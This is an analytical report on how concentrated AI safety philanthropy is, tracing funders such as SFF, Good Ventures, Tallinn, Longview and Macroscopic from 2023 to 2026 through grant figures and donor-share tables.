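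Even the 2025 total includes money that SFF may never pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that $9.7m of the $34.33m was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in the S-process, because the software also counted the outside money they would have to raise. Tallinn called this an experiment to make applicants fundraise more widely, since competition for SFF's money had become intense. SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of grants that its recommenders would have made with a bigger budget, hoping other donors would fund them.

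### The second donor's growth in 2023

McAleese estimates that in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46m to AI safety, SFF about $30m (including Lightspeed Grants), and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3m. The next table shows these amounts and what the shares would have been if SFF's giving had stayed at its estimated 2022 level of roughly $10m.

| | SFF at $10m | SFF at $30m |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the three funders | $60.3m | $80.3m |
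| Open Philanthropy's share | 76% | 57% |
| Top-two share | 93% | 95% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Equivalent number of equal donors | 1.6 | 2.1 |

SFF's growth lowered the largest donor's share by 19 percentage points but slightly raised the top two donors' combined share. The shares always move this way when the second-largest donor gives more and everyone else's giving stays the same. The extra money raises the field's total, which lowers the largest donor's share, but it also adds to the top two donors' combined giving.

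Small organisations still gained from the change because they had a second funder that could make large grants. The safety nonprofit FAR AI received $3.1m from SFF in the first half of 2023, compared with the $460,000 grant from Open Philanthropy that McAleese lists for that year. The Center for AI Safety, however, received more from Open Philanthropy ($4.0m) than SFF recommended for it (about $0.9m).

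The 57% could be a few points off in either direction. McAleese lists SFF's grant to the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center as $325,000, but SFF's own list shows $3,247,000. If his data contains the same error, SFF gave about $33m and Open Philanthropy's share was 55%. Open Philanthropy also gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1m that year. If two thirds of that went to AI, crediting that portion to Good Ventures raises the largest-donor share to 60% and the top-two share to 97%.

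The 95% is too high for the whole field because there were other funders besides these three. FLI spent about $9.8m in 2023, not counting its known grants to related bodies. Including all of that spending, and crediting FLI with its contribution to SFF's round, lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 52% and the top-two share to 84%.

### Who paid for the 2026 round

SFF recommended $63.13m in its 2026 Main Round, up from $34.33m in 2025 and far above its estimate of $14–28m. Tallinn is funding $34.10m of this, almost exactly what he funded in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz is funding the other $29.03m, which accounts for all of the growth.

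Moskovitz's share is larger if matching pledges are excluded. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list, about $9.0m of Tallinn's $34.10m depends on recipients raising money elsewhere, but none of Moskovitz's money does. That leaves $25.1m from Tallinn and $29.0m from Moskovitz, which is 54% of the unconditional total. Tallinn's unconditional giving has barely changed from $24.6m in 2025.

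Earlier SFF rounds had also been run for more than one funder, although Manifund calls this one the first. Jed McCaleb, who had been one of MIRI's main donors, put about $250,000 into each of four rounds in 2020 and 2021. The Casey and Family Foundation funded a $500,000 grant to Lightcone in 2021. In late 2023, SFF named both Tallinn and FLI as funders of the round, and FLI contributed $1.5m. FLI then put $1.0m into the flexHEG round, and Blake Borgeson added $0.4m.

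These contributions made up about $4.4m of the roughly $154m that SFF organised before 2026, so attributing the whole sum to Tallinn would overstate his giving by only about 3%. But doing the same for 2026 would credit him with Moskovitz's entire contribution.

This mistake lowers the largest-donor share by $29.03m divided by the field's total. That would be about 5 percentage points if the total were still about $612m, the sum of Manifund's 2025 figures and FLI's spending. The error would be smaller if the field has grown, or if some of the $29.03m went to causes other than AI. The mistake distorts Tallinn's own total much more, nearly doubling it.

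Tallinn contributed to all 115 grants, and Moskovitz contributed to 70 of them. Tallinn alone is funding $2.2m for the evaluation nonprofit METR, mostly as a matching pledge, and $1.3m for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Moskovitz's largest contribution is $3.0m of the $3.7m for Lightcone, which Open Philanthropy had refused to help with its FTX debts in 2023. The same donor's money can therefore go to different grantees depending on who chooses the grants, and counting by donor misses that independence.

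SFF divides its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six and two groups of three, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. The three people on the Freedom Track recommended $31.22m, about half of the round, though SFF had expected $2–4m. The six on the Main Track recommended $13.49m.

### The dispute over the round

Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF's software and operations, clashed with some evaluators over the 2026 round. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash, and that the company had not gone ahead with some grants the evaluators recommended. The company says it does not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend funding for work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

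It had also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Manifund reports that the company later said this panel had no power to decide, and that it had wrongly described the panel in earlier messages as able to approve or veto grants. The company named four of the members: the Center for AI Safety, CHAI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All but CHAI also received grants in the round.

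The round's total has also changed since the announcement, falling from the $64.58m SFF recommended on September 30 to $63.13m by mid-October. During that time, SFF withdrew one researcher's grant over public statements it found objectionable.

The dispute shows that the S-process does not fully separate donors from grant decisions. Donors could always change the final amounts, and in 2026 the company also blocked some grants. An applicant with an enthusiastic recommender could still lose funding, and the published list does not show how many did.

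### Tallinn's other channels

SFF has never handled all of Tallinn's giving. His 2024 total of $51m is about $12m more than he gave through SFF that year, though some of the gap may be because grants are dated differently in the two totals.

Lightspeed Grants was the largest of the other channels in 2023. In its first round, it recommended nearly twice what it had planned. That round ran at the same time as SFF's second round, with different recommenders but many of the same applicants. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid giving anyone too much.

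Tallinn also makes some gifts on his own. In 2023 he gave $1m to the MIT group of FLI president Max Tegmark, although the S-process recommended only $223,000. SFF's main grant list still shows the smaller figure, so a total based on that list would omit $777,000.

For 2026, Tallinn has promised at least $5m towards a prize for AI companies that inspect one another's security under independent supervision. He would give up to $5m more, apparently $1 for every $2 from other donors.

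The newest channel is Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka of Lightcone announced in July 2026. Its process is modelled on SFF's but meant to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time. It plans to hold monthly rounds, and some participants can make grants immediately and be repaid from the next round. It charges donors 5%, with 3% going to Lightcone Commons and 2% to the evaluators.

Tallinn offered $10m for the first round on condition that other donors also gave $10m. The launch announcement listed about $5m from Moskovitz, at least $5m from two anonymous donors, and about $2m each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. With Tallinn's $10m and two smaller gifts, the total was at least $24.3m, of which Tallinn would have supplied 41% and Moskovitz 21%. The two funds were partly passing on money from other funders. Open Philanthropy and SFF had both supported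 the Long-Term Future Fund, and SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund in 2024.

By November 1, Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45m, but it had stopped publishing what most donors gave, so the source of about $21m is unknown. If all of that came from new donors, Tallinn's share of the round would be 22%, but if he or Moskovitz gave more than they first offered, the round could be almost as concentrated as SFF's.

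Tallinn's giving has stayed roughly level since 2024, even though the total that SFF organised has grown by more than half. He gave $51m in 2024, and his figure for 2026 is $49.1m, which includes his part of the SFF round, his $10m offer and his $5m minimum for the prize.

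## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas, 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding what it called "a handful of sub-causes", which left some AI safety groups much more dependent on Tallinn. It also announced that, by default, it would enter no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and it still planned to give more overall. It had already told the affected grantees. It apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

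The withdrawal was too small to change the largest donor's share much. If Good Ventures had cut a full 10% from the $63.6m that McAleese lists for 2024 and spent the savings on nothing else, its share of that year's philanthropic funding would have fallen from 72% to 70% ($57.2m of $81.9m). If it had moved the money to other AI safety groups instead, its share would not have changed.

In each area Good Ventures left, one household's decision removed the field's biggest source of money. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a forum post about the announcement, that "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. He said Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that needed much of Good Ventures' attention and would speed up its plans to advise other donors.

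### What Good Ventures dropped

Neither post gave a full list. Berger's only example was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, which his staff had wanted to explore. Commenters added work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. The fullest list for AI safety came in December from Benjamin Todd, one of the evaluators in SFF's 2024 round. Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), named four categories, in his own words rather than Good Ventures':

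- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- "post-alignment" problems, which could remain even if AI systems did what their developers intended, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality
- outreach to high school students, such as the Non-Trivial programme

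People disagreed about how far the political exclusion went. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, Habryka said that people at or close to Open Philanthropy agreed it was very hesitant to fund anything "right-coded". Another participant had called an earlier version of this claim false, without elaborating. A third cited Open Philanthropy's immigration policy grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and its 2021 grant to the American Conservative Union for a criminal justice programme. None of these grants were for AI policy, and the 2021 grant came well before the change, so they are weak evidence of what Good Ventures would fund in 2024.

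The withdrawal from Lightcone had begun before the announcement. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*, Lightcone was to receive $2.96m over two years, with $2.59m for LessWrong and exploratory projects and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work.

### Concentration within part of the field

Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding, and often 80% of the budgets of groups it supported. He guessed that many groups in the excluded categories had access to only about 25% of the available money. That fits a Good Ventures share of about 75%, close to the 72% from McAleese's table. If the share was about 58%, as SFF's fuller totals suggest, these groups could have had access to up to 42%, provided every other donor was willing to fund them.

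He also estimated that projects from the excluded groups needed 1.5 to 3 times as much expected good per dollar to win a grant in SFF's round.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen without any change in the overall share. Good Ventures gives $75m of a field's $100m a year, Tallinn gives $15m, and ten small donors give $1m each. Good Ventures then moves the $7m it had been giving to the excluded groups to other groups. Tallinn fills part of the gap by moving $4m from other groups to the excluded ones.

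| Amounts in $m | Good Ventures | Tallinn | Small donors | Total | Largest donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, before | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 | 75% |
| Whole field, after | 75 | 15 | 10 | 100 | 75% |
| Excluded groups, before | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 70% |
| Excluded groups, after | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 86% |
| Other groups, before | 68 | 13 | 9 | 90 | 76% |
| Other groups, after | 75 | 9 | 9 | 93 | 81% |

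The excluded groups lose 30% of their money, and 86% of what remains now comes from Tallinn. The other groups also depend more on one donor, because Tallinn has moved money away from them. These changes don't appear in the field-wide figures, where the largest donor's share stays at 75% and the top two donors' combined share stays at 90%.

If Tallinn instead raises his giving by $4m, Good Ventures' field-wide share falls to 72% ($75m of $104m). The excluded groups still depend on him exactly as much as in the table, even though funding for the field looks more diversified. The real response probably included some new money, since SFF's total for all causes rose by about a quarter in 2024.

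In 2024, Tallinn was probably about as dominant among the donors still open to the excluded groups as Good Ventures was in the whole field, though somewhat less so if Longview was willing to fund them. Without Open Philanthropy, McAleese's table lists $24.7m of philanthropic funding for that year, 53% of it from SFF. SFF's share rises to 75% ($35m of $46.5m) with a fuller estimate of its AI giving, then falls to 59% if all of FLI's spending is also counted. Adding Longview, which the table omits, would lower it further.

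### The case for narrowing

Good Ventures said its rapid expansion into new areas had stretched its leaders too thin. They wanted to focus on strategies they believed in and had time to engage with, even though this meant passing up valuable grants.

Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation under Berger's post. He objected to people summarising his reasons as "PR risk", because energy, attention, stress and political influence were also constraints, and tighter ones than money. The insect welfare grants, for example, were small, but he had thought about the subject for a long time without being convinced, and he wanted someone who believed in it to take over. He also felt responsible for what his money paid for, and did not want to discover that it had given a platform to someone he loathed.

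He had first tried to exclude individual grants, but his impression of a grant when it was made poorly predicted whether he would regret it. He also said he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. He therefore settled on broad exclusions, accepting that they would rule out some good projects.

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent grantmaker, so that someone else would be responsible for unusual grants. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. As an example, he said people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 Good Ventures had funded unrelated work by a group that later backed Boudin.

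His account suggests that the concentration of funding partly caused the withdrawal. When one donor pays for most of a field, people blame that donor for nearly everything in it and for whatever it declines to fund. Berger similarly argued that more donors would make the funding more stable by reducing the time and energy that Good Ventures had to spend.

### The critics' case

Habryka, the most persistent critic in the discussion, argued that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods and associations while claiming to be reducing its number of priorities. Lightcone was excluded even though it worked on AI safety, which remained a priority. Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes" had been necessary because he could not know every grantee. The announced limits of 5% and 10% measure the size of the sub-causes across Good Ventures' giving, but a group can lose all of its Good Ventures money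 because of one part of its work.

Habryka also predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff would no longer be able to make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial", but said it was a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge". Moskovitz said the constraint existed only because staff had no other donors to refer these grants to, and he expected some to come forward.

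Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed most about whether the withdrawal would attract donors or drive them away. Habryka thought unusual groups and topics, including MIRI and the study of wild animal suffering, had helped bring Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb into the field. Moskovitz thought the movement had become less appealing to other funders as Good Ventures expanded. Early records partly support Habryka, because Tallinn and McCaleb were already giving to MIRI by 2014. But they did so before Good Ventures made any AI safety grants, so an unusual organisation can evidently attract donors without Good Ventures' help.

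Habryka also blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of other donors. He said its staff had discouraged him from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, and had declined to pay for Lightspeed's development. One commenter replied that Tallinn was the natural person to fund these projects, since they distributed his money. Habryka answered that he had designed Lightspeed to attract other donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had discouraged Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time the field had lost.

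The effects may have gone beyond the categories on Todd's list. In Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast interview, Habryka claimed that a project posing little risk to Moskovitz's reputation could now lose out if the low risk wasn't obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. This was an outsider's account, but Moskovitz had already conceded that his decisions seemed to be having an unintended chilling effect.

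There was also an argument for having one cautious main donor. A commenter who favoured more funders warned that new ones might be less careful about the movement's reputation, which the commenter thought the rapid spending of FTX's money had already damaged.

### Who filled the gap

SFF recommended $19.86m in its 2024 round, above its initial target of $5–15m. Todd attributed the increase to the attractive opportunities that Good Ventures had left open. The overshoot alone is weak evidence for this, because Lightspeed Grants had also far exceeded its target in 2023, before Good Ventures' announcement.

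The extra money did not fill every gap. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024), a forerunner of SFF's 2025 list, lists the grants that another $5m or $10m would have paid for. Todd warned that the list was not very reliable, because the evaluators had put less effort into it. His own suggestions included METR, which had not received Open Philanthropy money recently, Non-Trivial, which was $1m short, and the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy no longer supported. SFF gave the center $1.1m and its political arm $1.6m.

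Outside AI, Good Ventures stopped supporting the research organisation Rethink Priorities' work on invertebrates and wild animals. McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, promised to support the insect work through 2026, but a staff member said in late 2024 that the other projects still lacked secure funding.

In Habryka's *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Lightcone asked the public for $3m to cover the next twelve months. This was about $1m more than it expected to need in later years, partly because it had postponed a mortgage payment. It had about $200,000 in the bank. Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would reject a group involved in almost any amount of "rationality community building", even if most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety thought LessWrong was well worth funding.

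SFF could not easily replace the money Lightcone had lost. About half of SFF's evaluators usually had to abstain from recommending Lightcone because they were friends with its staff. Tallinn had also helped pay Lightcone's settlement with the FTX estate as an advance on future gifts, so he would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had held back $1.29m.

Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had kept only a sixth of its 2022 funding sources. It had lost two thirds when FTX and Good Ventures dropped out, and repaying Tallinn's advance would take another sixth. FTX's collapse therefore cost Lightcone about as much funding as Good Ventures' withdrawal did. Lightcone had already cut its annual spending from $8m to $3m during 2023. Buterin and McCaleb each gave it $1m that year.

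### What has changed since

Open Philanthropy hired its first director of partnerships in December 2024. It reported that its first pooled fund had raised $104m, but the fund was for reducing lead poisoning and Good Ventures was one of the contributors, so Open Philanthropy's early success with other donors is only limited evidence of diversification in AI safety funding.

Good Ventures partly reversed its position in October 2025. According to an update to Berger's post, Good Ventures was now open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants case by case. Open Philanthropy did not expect the change to make a huge difference in practice, because it could increasingly direct other donors to work that Good Ventures declined.

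The next day, Open Philanthropy published its appeal for more AI safety funders. It said that some outstanding opportunities still fell outside Good Ventures' scope, including some conservative policy groups. It also said it could typically find opportunities for outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, those that only just qualified for funding. That range overlaps with Todd's 1.5 to 3 but does not independently confirm it, because Open Philanthropy was trying to recruit donors and its figure also reflected the benefits of a more varied set of funders.

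The October update did not mention the rationality community, but Moskovitz is now funding 81% of Lightcone's grant in SFF's 2026 round.

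## Donors who entered or scaled up after 2023

People in the field had been predicting new funding for at least a year when Moskovitz said in 2024 that he expected other donors to take over work Good Ventures had dropped. Five grantmaking bodies opened in 2023: Lightspeed Grants, Manifund's regranting programme, an AI safety fund at the Foresight Institute (a technology nonprofit), the Nonlinear Network, and Meta Charity Funders, which supports the effective altruism movement. The Nonlinear Network had no public budget. The other four planned to give $8.5–9.7m that year, but more than half of that was Lightspeed's $5m, which came mostly from Tallinn, an existing donor in the field.

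Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, had noticed growing interest among individuals and foundations, and very roughly expected an extra $20–100m in donations in 2024. The estimate included gifts that Longview knew about but didn't advise on. Traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 45% chance that a major new donor would appear by the end of 2024. To count, the donor had to give at least $50m to reducing existential risk or similar causes, and seem likely to give that much every year.

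No such donor seems to have appeared in time. The 2024 data are too limited to test Longview's estimate properly, but the traceable extra money is at most $30m. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gave at most about $10m. Longview directed roughly $30m, up from a little over $10m in 2023, and some of that went to causes other than AI.

The funders that opened in 2023 stayed small. Manifund has given away $5.2m through regranting since then, including $2m from 13 regrantors in 2025. Foresight still makes grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000. But small funders can have more influence than their share of funding would imply. Manifund's regrantors gave the research group Timaeus its first $143,000 in August 2023, and Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won $160m from Coefficient Giving.

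Larger sums arrived in 2025 and 2026. The next table lists six funders that started or grew quickly, using figures from Manifund and the funders themselves.

| Funder | Active in AI safety | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Published or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | since 2018 | over $60m | $200m | 2025 published; 2026 a target that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | since 2021 or earlier | about $30m | up to $100m | 2025 from a wiki entry; 2026 a published ceiling for all its causes |
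| Astralis Foundation | since early 2025 or earlier | – | about $100m | Target in a job advertisement, with over $60m "mobilized" by August |
| AISTOF | since 2023 | about $15m | $25–40m | Manifund's estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | since 2025 or earlier | over $10m | $20m | 2025 published; 2026 Manifund's guess |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | since 2023 | – | about $10m | Manifund's guess, from a published pledge of €50m |

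### The Schmidts and Jan Beckers

Only Schmidt Sciences and GTR have backers who are both publicly named and fairly new to the field. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which mainly supports academic research. In February 2025 it announced an AI safety programme with 27 projects, and it later put their total funding at more than $10m. AI safety is a small part of its work on AI, most of which aims at beneficial uses and faster progress.

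It is unclear whether the Schmidts' giving is still growing. Their foundation chose another 21 projects, apparently in early 2026, without publishing a total. It also ran three calls for AI safety proposals that closed between May and August 2026. Decisions on the first two were due in the summer, but it had announced no winners by November 1. Michael Belinsky, who led the programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences has not named a successor. Manifund's guess of $20m for 2026 is therefore quite weak.

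The third call also shows how easily the same money can be counted under several donors. It offered up to $10m for research on the safety of systems with many interacting AI agents. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists five partners, including Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm Google.org, and ARIA, a British government agency. The partners have not said how much each is paying. Even the foundation's share may come from Macroscopic, which is on the list of growing funders and, according to the foundation, has committed $15m to it.

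Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, founded the Global Technology Risk Foundation (GTR) in Berlin with his sister Lisa in 2023. Its grantees include Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users. On September 14, 2026, he committed €50m over three to seven years and opened the GTR AI Safety Fund, a grant programme for individuals and young organisations in any country.

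The pledge amounts to €7–17m a year, which Manifund counts as about $10m for 2026. That is probably too high, because only three and a half months of the year remained, and GTR would spend €2–5m in that time at the pledged rate. Recording the whole commitment in 2026 would make Beckers look like a bigger donor than Tallinn, whose figure for the year is $49.1m.

### Macroscopic's older money

Four people, including Ruairí Donnelly, founded the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research. It became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and later took its current name. Its AI work covers misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems.

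Some of the charity's money came from FTX, by a different route from the Future Fund's. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* describes the arrangement. Donnelly was one of the first employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm and became chief of staff at FTX in 2019. FTX let early employees buy its token for 5 cents, a few weeks before public trading began at $1. Donnelly exchanged $562,000 of his salary for about 11.2 million tokens and had FTX send them to the charity. At the opening price they were worth $11.2m, about twenty times the salary he gave up.

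The charity made millions by selling tokens while Donnelly was still at FTX. By July 2022 it had around $200m in assets, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. It had an account stuck on the exchange after FTX collapsed, but unlike the Future Fund, it was still making grants three years later.

Macroscopic has increased its giving since 2023, but it was already a large donor in 2021, when it committed $15m to the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3m to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The earlier estimate of $86.6m for 2021, which excludes the big cryptocurrency gifts, does not include these commitments. Adding them lowers Open Philanthropy's share for that year from 67% to 55%, when awards are counted in full.

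How much more Macroscopic Ventures gave in 2025 is uncertain. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* puts the organisation's grants that year at around $30m, but Macroscopic Ventures' job advertisement *Operations Manager* says it had allocated $30m to grants and "impact" investments combined. If these are the same $30m, the grants came to less than that.

Manifund's 2026 figure has the same problem. It counts the full $100m as AI safety giving, but in another advertisement, Macroscopic's *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, the "up to $100M" covers both grants and investments, and the causes include animal welfare and the risks from fanatical ideologies. The $100m is better read as an upper limit on Macroscopic's AI safety giving that year.

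Macroscopic also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. Anthropic's value has risen since then, which could explain how a foundation that had about $200m in 2022 can plan to use up to half that amount in one year, but Macroscopic doesn't publish what its stake is worth.

### Longview, AISTOF and Astralis

The remaining three funders mostly direct other people's money. The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. Its clients can give directly to groups it recommends or pay into its funds, according to Longview's *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. Its full advisory service is for people who give more than $1m a year.

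Longview has published three totals for 2025. It reported over $50m in mid-November, in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), then over $60m, and over $75m in an August 2026 job advertisement. The $50m and $75m totals cover all of Longview's causes, including nuclear weapons. Manifund uses the $60m as Longview's AI safety figure, but it looks more like a running total for all causes from late in the year. Longview has not published the AI portion.

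The estimates for 2026 are rougher still. In the summer of 2026 Manifund expected Longview to direct $350m that year. A running total on Longview's website had risen from $89m at the end of 2025 to $266m in June, and Manifund doubled the $177m increase to cover a full year. By November it had cut the estimate to $200m, the target in Longview's old hiring materials. Longview had almost reached that target by June if the running total is right and didn't include several years' worth of promised gifts.

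Almost none of Longview's donors are public. Its private Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, but only donors and potential donors can see its reports. The Emerging Challenges Fund, the only one with a published number of donors, received $1.5m from 2,171 people in 2025, or 2% of the $75m. Longview is closing that fund.

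Good Ventures' money helps keep Longview running. Open Philanthropy gave Longview $15.96m in general support in October 2024, after an earlier grant of $4.02m. If Longview spends this money on staff and offices, it is correct to count its clients' gifts separately. Any part it grants to other groups would be counted twice.

AISTOF is also only partly open about its funding. JueYan Zhang, who used to work at the investment firm BlackRock, started it in 2023 to make fast grants for urgent needs. The fund says it has raised more than $30m and made over 150 grants with about one full-time employee. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* doesn't name any of the donors.

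The annual figures for AISTOF are guesses. An earlier version of the bulletin listed $10m, apparently by dividing $30m by three years. The current version lists $15m for 2025 and, citing private communications, $40m for 2026. Manifund's *Trace* estimates $25m for 2026. AISTOF's public account on Manifund's site shows $1.75m of grants in 2025, 12% of the $15m estimate, but the fund also gives through other channels.

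In 2025, Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, praised AISTOF and Longview for running funds and advising donors independently of it. It was itself advising more than 20 individual AI safety donors, and offered to connect people with AISTOF and Longview. The advisers therefore choose grants independently but may share clients. Zhang also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, so the six funders' judgements are not entirely separate.

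Astralis is a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister foundation. It supports AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia, including China, through a pooled fund called Shared Horizons. The fund's pilot raised $5.8m from five donors for 11 organisations, according to Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*. Astralis now reports well over a dozen donors in several countries and says none dominates. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, so its growth can't have come from new wealth at those companies.

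By August 2026 Astralis had "mobilized" more than $60m that year, twice what it had raised and spent in its first 18 months. That total may include more than grants from its own fund. When Astralis was hiring someone to expand Shared Horizons, it planned to deploy $15m through the fund and advise on another $10–20m outside it. Beckers is quoted on Astralis's homepage, and if he is also one of its donors, adding Astralis to GTR could count some of his money twice.

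### How much of the money is new

When Manifund first published its bulletin, it observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. AI had become much more prominent, but this had not yet brought in much money from people newly concerned about AI safety.

To test this, the next table groups the six funders by what is known about their donors. It uses Manifund's $40m for AISTOF in 2026 and takes the other figures at face value, so the totals are probably too high.

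| Source of the money | 2025 ($m) | Expected in 2026 ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Named newcomers: the Schmidts and Beckers | 10 | 30 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Mostly unnamed donors: Longview, AISTOF and Astralis | 75 | 340 |
| Total | 115 | 470 |

Newcomers definitely account for 9% of the money in 2025 and 6% in 2026. If every donor behind Longview, AISTOF and Astralis is new, the 2026 share is 79%. The 2025 column leaves out Astralis and GTR because neither has a figure for that year.

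Manifund's observation is right about most of the large grantmakers. Longview, Macroscopic and SFF all predate 2020. Astralis is an exception, but it and GTR were missing from the first version of the bulletin. The observation is harder to support for donors, because an established adviser can take on new clients. It has some support from Longview's extensive work in 2025 with people who were already convinced of the risks and wanted to give better, faster or more, though these people may still have been new donors.

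A wider definition of AI safety would include some much larger new donors. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year initiative by ten American foundations. At $100m a year, it would be larger than any entry in the 2025 column. But it focuses on the arts, work, democracy and education as well as security, and McAleese's definition excludes most of these. Open Philanthropy's climate comparison could include money of this kind.

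### Entries that faded

Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund at one point announced that it was giving $20m a year to AI safety. Manifund thinks this did not materialise, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. McCaleb has given to the field since at least 2013, so he would not have been a new donor. But another $20m in McAleese's table for 2024 would have cut Open Philanthropy's share of philanthropic funding from 72% to 59% and made McCaleb the second-largest donor.

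The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has made grants but appears to be winding down. It began in October 2023 with a little over $10m. Its administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over the fund. In December 2025 the fund named 11 more grantees, which had received over $5m in total, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It has announced no grantees since, and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

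The fund's money came from both industry and philanthropy. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the Forum's founding companies as supporters, as well as Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. The earlier calculation for 2024 counted the fund as corporate money and so left out some philanthropy, but the effect is small. Even if Tallinn and the foundations had supplied all $3m that McAleese lists for the fund that year, Open Philanthropy's share would have been 70% instead of 72%.

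The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has left even less of a record. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announced it as a spin-off in 2023. The fund lists no grants on its website, although it is one of the funders of Lightcone Commons. The Long-Term Future Fund, the main fund for small donors, shrank from $5–6m a year to $1.2m in 2025 and closed in August 2026, while the funds for rich donors were growing. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9m of the old fund's money.

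### What unnamed donors do to the shares

If SFF's giving is counted as $35m, Open Philanthropy gave $63.6m of the $110.1m in philanthropic funding in 2024, or 58%. Adding roughly $30m from Longview raises the total to $140.1m, though this generously assumes that all of it went to AI safety. The shares then depend on who Longview's clients were, so a single table entry for Longview can mislead in either direction.

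| Source of Longview's $30m | Largest donor's share | Top-two share | Equivalent number of equal donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new donor | 45% | 70% | 3.2 |
| Thirty new donors giving $1m each | 45% | 70% | 3.7 |
| Good Ventures | 67% | 92% | 2.0 |

Giving Longview one row in the table treats it as a single donor. If its money came from thirty people, the field was less concentrated than the table shows. If it came from Good Ventures, the largest donor's share was 22 percentage points higher than the table shows.

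The Good Ventures case is very unlikely, since Good Ventures has a much larger grantmaker of its own. The truth probably lies between the first two rows, because one or two very rich clients could easily supply most of an adviser's money. Counting an adviser as one donor also causes a larger error as the adviser grows. Longview ranks third in this example, so counting it as one donor does not affect the top-two share. But in 2025 it directed more than SFF did, so counting it that way would make its many clients look like a single donor, the second-largest in the field.

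## Coefficient Giving's expansion, 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was growing at the same time as these newer funders. In October 2026, Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants for 2025, worth $324.3m. The Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund, which supports work on several risks at once, lists another 43, worth $85.0m. The total is $409.3m, more than six times the $63.6m that McAleese counted for 2024.

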